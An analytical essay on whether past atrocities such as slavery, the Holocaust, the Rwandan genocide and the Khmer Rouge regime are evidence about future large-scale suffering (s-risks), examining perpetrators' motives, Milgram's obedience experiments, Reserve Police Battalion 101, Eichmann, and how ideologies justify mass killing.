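# Historical atrocities and institutionalized cruelty as evidence about future suffering

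## What would make past atrocities evidence about future suffering?

Historians and social scientists have studied at length how slavery, genocide, prison camps and state torture came about. In a smaller literature, writers who care about the very long-term future treat these events as evidence that much larger suffering is possible in the centuries or millennia ahead. The usual term is suffering risk, or s-risk, which means a risk of suffering far greater than all that has occurred on Earth so far.

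Proponents tend to make the claim in a line or two. *S-risks*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists among its reasons for concern that "There are precedents, like factory farming, wild animal suffering and slavery." Baumann (2017), in an introduction for the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, wrote that "historical precedents do exist" and gave factory farming as the example. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research group, adds slavery and claims that most of the ways someone might deliberately cause such suffering also have precedents.

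None of these cases is itself an s-risk. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, excludes even animal farming, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. He also grants that the scenarios in question may have no comparable precedent in history, so ordinary evidence-based methods do not straightforwardly apply. This seems to conflict with the claim that precedents exist, unless the precedents resemble s-risks in how the suffering comes about rather than in its amount. Baumann does seem to mean this, since he calls factory farming "structurally similar" to an s-risk and smaller in scale. So history can at most supply evidence about mechanisms, and the past cases don't show whether a mechanism would still work at a vastly greater scale.

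### Terms for atrocities

A mass atrocity is large-scale, organised violence against people who cannot defend themselves, including genocide, mass killing and enslavement. Genocide is the intended destruction, in whole or part, of a communal group. The states that drafted the 1948 United Nations convention included national, ethnic, racial and religious groups but left out political ones, so political scientists use the term politicide when the killers define the group by its politics. R. J. Rummel's term democide covers all murder by governments, including deaths from reckless indifference to life, such as those of prisoners whom officials leave to starve.

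Each term covers different cases. A planter who works people to death to grow sugar commits neither genocide nor politicide, because he isn't trying to destroy a group, and he fits awkwardly under democide because he is a private person. Death counts also miss much of the suffering that s-risks concern. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an online essay, ranks atrocities by deaths because deaths are the easiest harm to measure, but it gives the counterexample of North Korea, where the regime has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades while most of the country's 26 million people live in misery.

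### Agential, incidental and natural suffering

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering would arise, and past atrocities can be sorted the same way. Agential suffering is intended by someone. During the Great Purge of the 1930s, for example, Stalin's secret police deliberately tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to invented acts of treason. Incidental suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal. DiGiovanni puts slavery in this category, since slaveholders wanted cheap production and allowed the suffering because they gave their victims little moral consideration. He makes an exception for corporal punishment, and because owners relied heavily on the whip to get the work done, slavery belongs partly in each category.

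Natural suffering arises without any powerful agent. The Black Death is a human example, though more common examples in the s-risk literature are hunger, disease and predation among wild animals. Atrocities have perpetrators, so they are evidence only about agential and incidental suffering.

80,000 Hours lists indifference to other groups among the causes of agential s-risks, while Baumann treats it as characteristic of incidental s-risks. Baumann's classification is better for reasoning about the future, because someone who is indifferent to others' suffering will usually accept a painless method if it is no more expensive or difficult, while someone who wants them to suffer will not.

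### The argument in five steps

Baumann comes closest to giving a full argument. He lists three assumptions that he finds plausible: technological progress will probably continue and make space settlement feasible, advanced technology will make it easier to create unprecedented suffering, and people in power may not care enough about weaker beings. The precedents then enter as separate support. With the historical premise built in, the argument runs as follows:

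1. Certain motives have repeatedly produced mass suffering.
2. Those motives will persist.
3. The capacity to act on them will grow.
4. Restraints on them will not grow as fast.
5. Therefore, much larger suffering is possible.

Step 1 is a causal claim, and a list of atrocities does not establish it. Better evidence would show the same motive preceding mass suffering in largely unconnected societies, and would account for cases where the motive was present but no atrocity followed. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, face this difficulty when they discuss dictators. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits and were directly involved in several of the greatest atrocities in history, and that similar people could do extraordinary harm again "if the past is any guide to the future". They also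 acknowledge that political instability or extremist ideology may explain more than personality does, and that historians may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. The second concern applies to any motive inferred from the outcome.

Evidence for step 2 has to come from surveys, experiments and comparisons between cultures as well as from history. DiGiovanni makes a historical argument about one motive, the wish to see wrongdoers suffer. This wish appears throughout history, so it is probably not a fluke of a single culture, and it is relatively likely to last unless people argue against it. The argument seems fair for dispositions with deep roots in human psychology, but it is much weaker for motives that depend on an economic arrangement. A cheaper way to produce sugar or meat would remove the reason for the suffering even if human nature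 stayed the same. Baumann mentions that cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, could make conventional animal farming obsolete.

Growth in capacity looks like the safest of the four premises, but it supports little by itself. Baumann concedes in a footnote that advanced technology makes everything easier, and so proves nothing without a motive. He refers to the "giant cheesecake fallacy", the mistake of inferring that enormous cheesecakes will exist because future beings will be able to bake them. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* accordingly separates the power of sadism relative to other preferences from agents' capacity to keep control over the long-term future. The useful historical evidence for step 3 would be cases where perpetrators wanted to do more but stopped for lack of means.

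The argument depends mostly on step 4. In *Human Evil*, a psychologist's account of why people commit violence, Baumeister (2020) expects the root causes of evil to persist for the foreseeable future. He is still fairly hopeful, because he thinks people can reduce violence without removing those causes, by strengthening restraints, above all self-control. If he is right, steps 1 to 3 could all be true and the world could still grow less cruel. Althaus and Baumann describe the opposite case, in which a dictator gains permanent control of the whole Earth and nobody is left to restrain his sadistic tendencies. To decide between these possibilities, one would want to compare similar rulers and institutions under strong and weak checks, and to ask which past limits on cruelty existed only because perpetrators lacked the power to do more.

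The conclusion in step 5 is modest and, read strictly, hardly needs history, since something can be possible without ever having happened on any scale. The precedents show that people have acted on the motives in question, which a thought experiment cannot show. They do not show how likely future mass suffering is. That would require knowing how often such motives lead to mass suffering, and a set of cases that writers picked for being terrible cannot provide that rate. Baumann says that concern about s-risks is compatible with thinking a future free of suffering quite possible.

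### Four sources, and what each wants

Step 1 refers to "certain motives" without naming them. Baumann suggests four sources of suffering. Indifference means letting harm happen while pursuing something else. Ideology means seeing a group as an enemy or as an obstacle to a better world. Retribution means making people suffer because they supposedly deserve it, and sadism is pleasure in the suffering itself. Baumeister, who starts from individual violence, has a slightly different list of four: material or other gain, threatened egotism (roughly, wounded pride), idealism and sadism. The lists are more similar than they seem. A planter's motive is gain, and indifference is why other people's pain does not stop him. Indifference is therefore not strictly a motive, so step 1 has to mean indifference combined with an ordinary aim such as profit.

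The most important factor for prediction is whether the perpetrator wants suffering for its own sake (a terminal motive) or as a means to something else (an instrumental motive). Sadists have a terminal motive, and so do strict retributivists, who think the suffering of the guilty is good in itself and would want it even if it deterred nobody. Ideological motives can be of either kind. A revolutionary may kill because he believes utopia requires it, or because he has come to see the enemy's pain as good in itself.

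Suffering can be intended without being wanted for its own sake, as a stock example from ethics shows. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's version, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, two bombers each expect to kill children. Terror Bomber intends to kill them in order to bring about victory, while Strategic Bomber intends to destroy a munitions plant and knows that the children will die. If the children left the area the night before, Strategic Bomber would fly as planned and be glad they were gone, but Terror Bomber would have to look for another target. Yet Terror Bomber does not want the deaths for their own sake either, and would stay at home if the enemy surrendered. His killing is agential and instrumental. Stalin's interrogators were in much the same position when they wanted only a confession.

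Proponents of the argument from precedent disagree about which motives to worry about. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk *S-risks*, Max Daniel argued that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger, since severe suffering does not require rare motives such as sadism or hatred. He cited most wars and factory farming as historical evidence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* takes nearly the reverse view. It argues that intentional killings reveal the most about terminal preferences, which best predict future harm because a civilisation with enough technology can eliminate accidents and side effects, leaving the harm that powerful people want. Deaths from infection and starvation have already fallen steeply since 1800.

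The reasoning holds only for harms that someone with power wants to end. People fought infectious disease because they and their children died of it. Over the same two centuries, technology multiplied the number of farmed animals, whose suffering was just as unintended, but nobody with power had a comparable reason to end it. A defender of the essay can answer that even faint concern will be enough as technology reduces the sacrifice that kindness requires, and Baumann allows that weak benevolence "might go a long way". That may be right, but it depends on how small the sacrifice becomes and how faint the concern is, and the case of farmed animals so far counts against it. If Daniel is right, plantations and factory farms are more informative precedents than the Holocaust and the Great Purge, while the essay's view implies the reverse.

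### One beating, several explanations

In practice it is hard to tell which source explains even a single act. Suppose a guard in a Nazi concentration camp beats a prisoner. He may do it because he believes what his superiors taught him. Nuremberg Media's *Profession commandant of concentration camps* (2021) recounts that Rudolf Höss, later the commandant of Auschwitz, recalled Theodor Eicke, who developed the camps' administrative model, deliberately instilling in future guards a fierce hatred for enemies of the Reich. The guard may also think the prisoner deserves the beating. The abstract of *Benedikt Kautsky's Description of the Concentration Camp Hierarchy* (Kautsky 1961), a retrospective account, gives the camps' purpose as punishment through humiliation, torture and economic exploitation, which combines retribution with gain. Or the guard may simply want the prisoner to work faster,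 or he may enjoy beating him.

Franz Stangl, the commandant of the Treblinka death camp, gave another explanation. The journalist Gitta Sereny asked him what the point of the cruelty was if the Nazis were going to kill the prisoners anyway. "To condition those who actually had to carry out the policies," he replied, in a passage of her 1974 book that Calvin Seminary reproduces. On this account, the cruelty was a means of preparing the killers for their work. Teaching material from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, draws attention to Stangl's detachment in the same interviews, particularly his ability to see human beings as cargo or cattle.

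The explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change. A guard who only wants output has no reason to hit a prisoner who meets the quota, and a machine that did the work would end the beatings altogether (though he might then let the man starve). A guard who believes the doctrine will see the prisoner as an enemy whatever the prisoner does, so he will stop only if the leadership drops the doctrine or names a new enemy, or if he loses faith himself. A guard who is punishing a crime ought to stop if he sees proof that he has the wrong man. That proof would make no difference to a sadist, who can be expected to hold back only when someone is watching. Baumeister draws a similar contrast from the victim's side. Victims can often buy off an attacker who wants money, but idealists are harder to compromise with, and victims of sadists are worst off because their suffering is itself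 the reward.

More power would also let the first guard replace his prisoners with something cheaper, but it would let the sadist do as he liked. So step 3 has no single answer for all four sources.

Real perpetrators have mixed motives. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may believe it morally good to inflict it on wrongdoers, but allows that the two may not be clearly separable. Sadistic people may be drawn to a creed that permits them to inflict suffering. Perpetrators' own accounts of their motives are also unreliable. Höss, who ran Auschwitz, wrote that he sympathized too much with the prisoners, and Stangl presented himself as a man controlled by circumstances and superiors, although Sereny pointed out the choices he had had. A guard's behavior on days when nobody had ordered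 a beating is better evidence than either man's account of his feelings.

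## Why do ordinary people take part in mass killing?

Höss and Stangl made careers in the camps, but mass killing also takes shooters, guards, drivers and clerks, most of whom had led unremarkable lives before it began. *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?* (McDoom 2013) describes a growing consensus among scholars that little distinguishes the perpetrators of genocide as individuals, apart from their sex and age. This matters for step 1 of the argument from precedent because, if only cruel or fanatical people could do the work, their number would limit how much killing a regime could organise. If almost anyone could do it, that limit hardly exists, and the motives that would have to persist into the future include common ones, such as wanting to get along with colleagues and neighbours.

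### Milgram's experiment

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, recruited people from the New Haven area for what he called a study of memory and learning. Each volunteer acted as "Teacher" to a "Learner", a mild-mannered man who was in fact an actor. The Teacher tested the Learner on pairs of words and was told to punish each mistake with an electric shock. The machine had 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. It delivered no shocks to the Learner, but Milgram took great care to make the volunteers believe it did.

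The Learner, following a script, shouted at 150 volts that his heart was bothering him and that he refused to go on, and at 330 volts he screamed to be let out. When a Teacher hesitated, the Experimenter used four set prods, which began with "Please continue" and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on". In this version, which became the standard baseline, 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts, as Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) recount in *Shock Treatment*. Psychiatrists Milgram asked beforehand had expected about one person in a thousand to do so.

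Milgram argued that people who accept an authority can enter an "agentic state". They concentrate so hard on carrying out their instructions well that they lose sight of the consequences, and they leave responsibility for the result to the person in charge. He thought the same explanation applied to the Holocaust.

Milgram's baseline obedience rate of 65 percent measures how well one carefully built situation worked, so it cannot serve as an estimate of how many people would kill under orders. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry) pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found an overall rate of 43.6 percent. *Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers, 2020), a review of what researchers learned once Yale opened Milgram's papers, reports that after his first trials Milgram deliberately looked for a set-up in which most people would obey. For instance, he raised the number of switches from 12 to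 30 so that each step up was smaller.

Changes to the situation had large effects on obedience. When the Teacher had to press the Learner's hand onto a shock plate, 30 percent obeyed to the end, and when two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, everybody stopped. Milgram's 1974 book describes two other versions that more closely resemble mass killing. In one, two actors posing as fellow teachers refused partway through, and only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum shock. In the other, somebody else worked the switches while the volunteer did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. A deportation needs many more people in supporting roles than in firing squads.

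The agentic state does not explain this range very well. Haslam and colleagues point out that obedience ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the versions, and that it was not consistently higher in the versions that did more to encourage volunteers to hand over responsibility.

### Why the volunteers continued

The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a different explanation, which they call engaged followership. They think the volunteers continued because they identified with the Experimenter and the science he represented, and stopped when they identified more with the Learner. Their best evidence is that almost everyone who heard the fourth prod, the only one that is clearly an order, refused to go on. These volunteers had already resisted three prods, so they may simply have been the most stubborn. But Haslam and colleagues cite a milder experiment in which different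 people heard different prods, and the order was again the least effective.

They also restaged Milgram's study with 14 professional actors, who developed characters and then played them in the experiment without knowing what it would involve. Characters who identified more with the Experimenter than with the Learner gave stronger shocks. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because there were only 14 actors and they described their loyalties only afterwards.

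Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, listened to 91 interviews with Milgram's volunteers, which the man playing the Experimenter had secretly recorded straight after the sessions. Forty-six of these volunteers had given every shock. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) gives the results for those 46. Seventy-two percent said at least once that the Learner had not really come to harm, just under 60 percent said they had been following instructions, and fewer than 25 percent mentioned the importance of the experiment. Across all 91 interviews, only six people used the word "science" or "scientific".

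Haslam and Reicher (2018) replied in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that the interviews had put volunteers on the defensive, leading them to answer an implied accusation instead of praising science. They added that trusting the Experimenter not to allow serious harm is itself a sign of identifying with him. The point about self-defence is fair, and it applies equally to what Höss and Stangl said about themselves. But if trust in the Experimenter counts as engaged followership, it is hard to think of anything an obedient volunteer could have said that would count against the theory. In *Multiple compliant processes*, Hollander and Turowetz (2018) answered by keeping engaged followership as one explanation among several, which seems reasonable.

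The volunteers' behaviour is better evidence than their own accounts of it. In *From legitimate to illegitimate violence* (*Political Psychology*, 2025), David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed 136 complete recordings from four versions of Milgram's obedience experiment that were close to the baseline. For every shock, the volunteer acting as Teacher was supposed to take five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. According to Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, none of the fully obedient volunteers followed this procedure throughout. They always pressed the lever, but they broke another rule in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences. Most often they read the next question while the Learner was screaming, so that he could not hear it and was bound to get another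 shock. Volunteers who later quit had broken the rules in 30.6 percent of the sequences they completed.

Part of this gap may come from timing, because violations were uncommon early in the session, rose sharply as the protests grew and stayed high until the last shock, and the people who quit had fewer late sequences to count. Even so, a rate of nearly half is hard for both theories to explain. Someone absorbed in carrying out instructions, or devoted to the science, should have run the memory test more carefully. Kaposi and Sumeghy grant that they cannot tell from recordings of behavior whether the cause was stress, forgetfulness or a way of coping.

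In Milgram's obedience experiments, the Experimenter's silence may have mattered, since he rarely corrected participants. In Kaposi's essay *Please continue*, which draws on 140 sessions, the politest of the Experimenter's four scripted prods was by far the most common. Participants almost always carried on after hearing it, but tended to leave when he tried to argue. This is hard to reconcile with Gina Perry's account of the same archive. Smeulers reports that Perry heard something closer to bullying, with an Experimenter who invented new prods, although Perry thought the pressure was much greater in one late version than in the earlier ones.

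On the whole, the recordings of Milgram's experiments fit the view that volunteers were distressed but kept going because the experimenter treated nothing that happened as a reason to stop. This is disturbing, but it is far from mass killing. Most of the obedient volunteers apparently told themselves that Yale would not let a man die, and nobody who shoots a prisoner at close range can believe anything similar.

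### Reserve Police Battalion 101

*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, is about a German police unit of roughly 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg, many of them working-class. Between July 1942 and November 1943, they shot at least 38,000 Jews in occupied Poland and forced about 45,000 more onto trains to Treblinka, making them responsible for some 83,000 deaths. Browning relied mainly on interrogations that West German prosecutors carried out in the 1960s.

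The battalion's first massacre took place on 13 July 1942 in the village of Józefów. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was visibly upset when he told the men that they had to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Once the shooting started, others asked their sergeants for different work, hid, or deliberately missed. Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of it. The rest kept shooting until they had killed around 1,500 people.

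Trapp offered his men a way out, whereas Milgram's Experimenter never volunteered one. Authority in Józefów was weak, and the men who refused suffered nothing worse than insults and unpleasant duties. Browning also notes that defence lawyers in the postwar trials could not document a single case of a German being severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. He therefore gives more weight to conformity than to obedience. In a passage that McDoom quotes, he writes that in almost any social group "the peer group exerts tremendous pressure on behaviour". A man who stepped out left his share of a horrible job to his comrades and risked looking like a coward. Many who did refuse said they were too weak to shoot, which avoided suggesting to the others that shooting was wrong.

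Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, used the same interrogations in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that the policemen shared a German form of antisemitism and killed because they believed Jews were a deadly enemy whom it was right to eliminate. If the men could refuse safely and did not, he saw no reason to explain the killing by pressure. He pointed to cruelty that nobody had ordered, photographs the men took as mementos, and how easily officers later found volunteers for hunts in the forests. Because the men were talking to prosecutors, he accepted their claims of reluctance only when other evidence supported them.

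Goldhagen had good reason to be suspicious, but, as Browning objected, his rule excludes most of the evidence that could have proved him wrong. For comparison, Browning looked at 14 men from Luxembourg in the battalion, who had not grown up in the German political culture that Goldhagen blamed. As far as the sparse testimony shows, they behaved much like the other men. Fourteen men are too few to settle the question, but their behavior suggests that a specifically German hatred was not necessary for taking part. Ideological conviction may still have made the killing easier and led some of the men to volunteer.

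Browning describes a mixed unit, with a core of increasingly eager killers, a larger group who shot when assigned to but did not seek it out, and a minority of less than a fifth who refused to shoot or avoided it. Goldhagen's evidence fits the eager men best, while Browning's account is more convincing about the large middle group, without whom the battalion could not have killed on such a scale.

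### Eichmann as a test

Policemen in a forest could see what they were doing, but Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, worked mostly from an office. Brannigan (2013) notes in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* that Milgram took Eichmann as his model. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on Eichmann's trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), where she coined the phrase "the banality of evil". She saw a man who spoke in clichés, cared about his career and seemed unable to think from anyone else's point of view. Readers turned him into a thoughtless bureaucrat who managed the trains without considering where they went.

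The philosopher Bettina Stangneth tested that picture against what Eichmann had said before his capture. Her *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on the extensive notes and transcripts he left in Argentina, including long conversations in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch former SS man, and a circle of Nazi sympathisers. In these conversations, Eichmann rejected the idea that he had merely taken orders. He said he would have been satisfied only if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews he counted as the enemy. Stangneth concludes that Eichmann played the role of a dull clerk in the Jerusalem courtroom to save his life.

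Eichmann's wartime conduct fits the Argentine version of him better, although he could have been playing a role in Argentina too, since he had an audience to impress. In late 1944, when Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wanted to halt the deportations from Hungary, Eichmann obstructed him as far as he dared, whereas a man who only followed orders would have stopped. Arendt described this episode herself and explained that Eichmann took Hitler's will to be the real law. She claimed that he failed to think, and a convinced Nazi can fail to think in her sense. Stangneth's evidence therefore weakens the popular version of the thesis, and Milgram's use of it, more than it weakens what Arendt herself wrote.

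The evidence about Eichmann also supports Haslam and Reicher, because their idea of engaged followership describes him far better than it describes Milgram's volunteers in New Haven. He believed in the cause and used his own initiative to advance it. But he was one senior official, and his commitment is weak evidence about why the railway staff and local police did what his office asked.

### Who killed in Rwanda, and who did not

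Courts mostly collect evidence about people they accuse, so scholars often know a good deal about the killers and little about similar people who stayed at home. Omar McDoom's work on Rwanda is unusual in studying both. In April 1994, after the president was assassinated, Hutu extremists seized control of the government and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. McDoom estimates that they and their followers murdered between 491,000 and 522,000 Tutsi in just over three months, according to E-International Relations' *Review*. For *The path to genocide in Rwanda*, McDoom (2020) interviewed more than 300 Rwandans and systematically compared those who took part in the violence with those who did not.

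McDoom estimates that one in four Hutu men organised or committed at least one act of violence, though his 2013 article put the share at one in five. Both figures are extraordinarily high for a civilian population, but they also mean that most Hutu men did not take part, even though the same war frightened them and the same government wanted their help. McDoom therefore objects to purely situational explanations, because they imply that everyone under similar pressure would have killed.

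In the 2013 article he studied one rural community, the sector of Tare. Local people reconstructed a list of all 3,426 residents as of April 1994, and assistants recorded the location of every home. Tare had 853 Hutu men aged 15 or over. Community courts and prisoners' confessions identified 188 of them (22 percent) as suspected killers, meaning members of a group that killed at least one person, and the courts convicted 91 (10.7 percent). The participants were most often between 25 and 44, and heads of households had at least six times other residents' odds of taking part, whereas theories of violence would predict mainly rootless young men.

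A man was also more likely to be a convicted killer if his neighbours were. His odds rose by about 4 percent for each percentage point increase in the share of convicted killers among neighbours within 100 metres. For convicted men, the effect disappeared by 300 metres. It was much stronger within the household, at 21 to 25 percent for each point. Living near someone who led the attacks had a weaker and less consistent effect, and having Tutsi neighbours did not make a man less likely to take part. *Antisocial capital* (McDoom 2014), a later study of social networks, found that perpetrators had larger networks than other people and more ties to other perpetrators. Ties of kinship and neighbourhood mattered most.

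McDoom thinks influence between people who meet every day is the likeliest explanation, but he says plainly that the data cannot prove it. Killers might have lived close together because they had something else in common. He answers that rural Rwandans rarely bought land to choose their neighbours, since sons usually built on land they inherited near their parents. That does rule out killers moving to be near each other. It also means that many neighbours were relatives, who could have shared a grievance or an upbringing without one persuading the other. And an attack group that collected men from door to door would leave the same pattern on a map. (This would still be a social process, though a more coercive one than persuasion.)

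In LSE's interview *Social networks and close quarters*, McDoom divides the killers roughly into extremists, opportunists and conformists. He first surveyed prisoners, who seemed quite ordinary, but then realised that many of the most committed killers were dead or still at large. Some of the evidence that perpetrators were ordinary may therefore come from studying those who were easiest to find.

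### Experiments on refusing

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has tried to study refusal directly. For *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022) recruited 144 students of Rwandan descent, all born after the genocide, and tested half in Rwanda and half in Belgium. Two volunteers took turns as "agent" and "victim". Over headphones, the agent heard 64 orders to give the other person a real, mildly painful shock and 32 orders not to, and pressed one of two buttons after each order. In two of the three variants, each shock earned the agent a few cents. Nobody pressured the agents to obey, and they knew that the researchers would pay them for their time whatever they did.

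The students in Rwanda refused 3.66 percent of the orders to give a shock, and those in Belgium refused 36.26 percent. This difference is not a reliable measure of Rwandan obedience, because both groups had family roots in Rwanda, and a foreign researcher's orders may have meant something different to students at a Rwandan university than to students in Brussels. The results also depend heavily on the details of the method. In earlier variants with Belgian students, average refusal ranged from about 7 to 61 percent.

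Across the sample, people refused more often if their brains responded more strongly to seeing the victim's pain, or if they said they had felt more responsible. The second finding fits Milgram's idea that obedient people give up responsibility. But the students rated their responsibility after the task, and someone who has just defied several orders has reason to feel that the choice was his own.

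In *When the brain says "No!"*, a brain-imaging study of 57 young adults in Belgium, Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024) warn that differences in populations and methods make earlier findings difficult to generalise. They add that the disobedience they observed can be interpreted only within their own set-up, where agents chose between two buttons and the shocks posed no actual danger. That seems right. The experiments may help explain what happens in a person who refuses to commit a small wrong when refusing is safe, but a farmer in Tare with an armed group at his door would have been in far more danger if he refused.

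### How much refusal has limited killing

Mass killing requires some people who want it and can organise it, usually a core who take part eagerly (a few because they enjoy it), and a much larger number who go along. It does not seem to require many cruel people. The total number of participants can be small. At Treblinka, around 30 German and Austrian staff and roughly 100 auxiliary guards murdered more than 800,000 people, using trains and gas chambers for much of what had required battalions of shooters elsewhere. The killers in Rwanda had mostly hand weapons and needed far more participants. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) estimates from court records that between 229,069 and 234,155 people were guilty of a violent offence, or nearly one for every two Tutsi who died.

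Individual refusal has been common, but it has done little to limit mass killing when enough other people were willing to take part. At Józefów, the men who dropped out left the work to others, who finished it the same day. In Rwanda, three-quarters of Hutu men stayed out of the violence, yet by McDoom's estimate about three-quarters of the Tutsi died. A man can still save a particular person by declining to shoot them or by hiding them in his house. But a regime with more willing people than it needs can excuse the unwilling, as Major Trapp did at Józefów, and machines that replaced reluctant perpetrators would make it need them even less.

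Refusal has done more when it came from people the organisers could not easily replace, or from many people at once. Arendt's book describes how Danish officials and ordinary citizens warned and hid the country's Jews in 1943, then ferried more than 7,000 of them to Sweden. Bulgaria's government, an ally of Germany, gave up plans to deport about 48,000 Jews after protests from politicians and church leaders, although it had already handed over more than 11,000 from territories it occupied. Neither country could have resisted Germany by force, but both withheld local cooperation, and German officials had too few men of their own to manage easily without it.

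The governor of Butare, the Rwandan prefecture that included Tare, opposed the genocide and kept most of the killing out for nearly two weeks, until the government dismissed him. Rwanda's new president then came to the commune to mobilise the Hutu population, and the killing in Tare began the next day. McDoom found other areas, however, where violence began early even though the local authorities opposed it.

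## How do ideologies make mass violence seem right?

Pressure from comrades may explain why a policeman at Józefów kept shooting, but not why his unit was shooting Jews, or why men who hated the job still thought somebody had to do it. Conformity pulls people towards whatever their group is doing, so the group's idea of what needs doing must come from somewhere else. In *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022), the political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard argues that it comes from ideology, by which he means any distinctive political worldview, including conservatism and environmentalism as well as Nazism.

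Ideology can shape mass killing even when few of the killers are committed believers. A man can act on an idea he only half believes because everyone he trusts takes it for granted, or on one he rejects because his superiors and friends expect him to behave as though he believed it. Browning's reluctant shooters fit this description well. Their comrades pressured them to shoot, and Nazi doctrine, through their orders, determined whom they shot. Scholars have long disagreed about whether ideology matters in mass killing, and Leader Maynard thinks both sides misunderstand how it would matter. One side pictures fanatics who kill for a utopia, while the other finds few such fanatics among the killers and concludes that ideology was a pretext.

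### From threat to duty

Leader Maynard lists six ideas that "security hardliners" use to justify killing civilians. They claim that the civilians are a threat, are guilty of serious crimes, and do not belong to the same community as everyone else. They praise the killing as tough and soldierly, and promise that it will bring great benefits later. They also dismiss every alternative until killing seems unavoidable.

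The ideas that justify mass violence depend on one another. If a group is seen only as a threat, that might justify no more than disarming its members or locking them up. If they are also seen as guilty, they seem to deserve worse, and when the whole group is believed to share the guilt, children are no longer spared as innocent. A large enough future benefit can seem to outweigh almost any present harm. Once killing seems to be the only way to achieve that benefit, a person who refuses to kill appears to be abandoning his own people.

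People don't have to give up ordinary morality to support mass violence, since most already accept self-defence and the punishment of criminals. Hardliners mainly change what people believe about the facts, and Leader Maynard points out that these beliefs can change much faster than values. He gives an example from Myanmar, where the army killed or drove out large numbers of Rohingya Muslims in 2017. The administrator of a village without Muslims, who had never met one, told a reporter that Muslims were violent and multiplied "like crazy". He thanked Facebook for giving him what he considered true information.

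### The Nazi genocide of the Jews

About half a million Jews lived in Germany in 1933, less than 1 percent of the population. Nazi leaders claimed that this minority had caused the defeat of 1918 and belonged to a world conspiracy that controlled both Soviet communism and Western finance. In January 1939, months before he himself began the war, Hitler told the German parliament that if Jewish financiers started another world war, the result would be the annihilation of the Jews in Europe. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, commanders told their troops that Jews and partisans were much the same. In his appointment diary for 18 December 1941, Himmler noted from a meeting with Hitler that the Jews were to be exterminated "as partisans".

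At first the shooting squads in the Soviet Union killed mostly men, but by late summer they were killing women and children too. Himmler explained this to party leaders in an October 1943 speech, saying he had no right to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge. The reasoning is monstrous, but it is still about security, and it shows how perpetrators can use the threat created by one killing to justify the next.

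Two days earlier he had told SS generals that they had a moral right, and a duty to their own people, to destroy a people that he claimed wanted to destroy them. He praised them for remaining "decent" after seeing hundreds of corpses lying together, and warned that any man who stole even one mark from the dead would die for it. A listener who felt sick at what he had done could take that feeling as proof of how much he had sacrificed.

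The Nazis promised an empire in the east, where German settlers would replace tens of millions of Slavs. From the start, Nazi doctrine ruled out letting Jews stay where they were, so until 1941 the regime mostly tried to drive them out. Officials planned a reservation near Lublin, then mass deportation to Madagascar, which required defeating Britain, and then deportation deep into Soviet territory, which required defeating the Soviet Union. In October 1941 Himmler banned Jewish emigration. Through its own wars and decisions, the regime had eliminated most of the alternatives to killing them.

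### The Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, communist guerrillas under Pol Pot, won Cambodia's civil war in April 1975. Within days they emptied the capital, Phnom Penh, of roughly two million people, telling many of them that American bombers were coming. By January 1979, between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people had died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease.

The new rulers called the people they had driven from the cities "new people" and distrusted them for having lived on the enemy's side. They treated the old government's soldiers and officials as guilty first, and then their families. According to one slogan, anyone pulling up grass had to pull up the roots. The rulers promised a self-sufficient communist country that would pay for industry with rice, and their 1976 plan set a target of three tonnes from every hectare, far more than Cambodian farmers had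 ever averaged.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes another slogan, that Angkar, the party leadership, "cannot make mistakes". Under this doctrine, a poor harvest was hard to explain except as sabotage. Local officials who reported a poor harvest therefore risked arrest, and those who invented a good one had to send away rice that their own people needed. Hunger brought more people under suspicion, and interrogators at Tuol Sleng prison made suspects name others. By 1978 the leadership was accusing people in the east of having "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds". It no longer counted them as part of the nation, despite their Khmer ancestry, and massacred them in great numbers.

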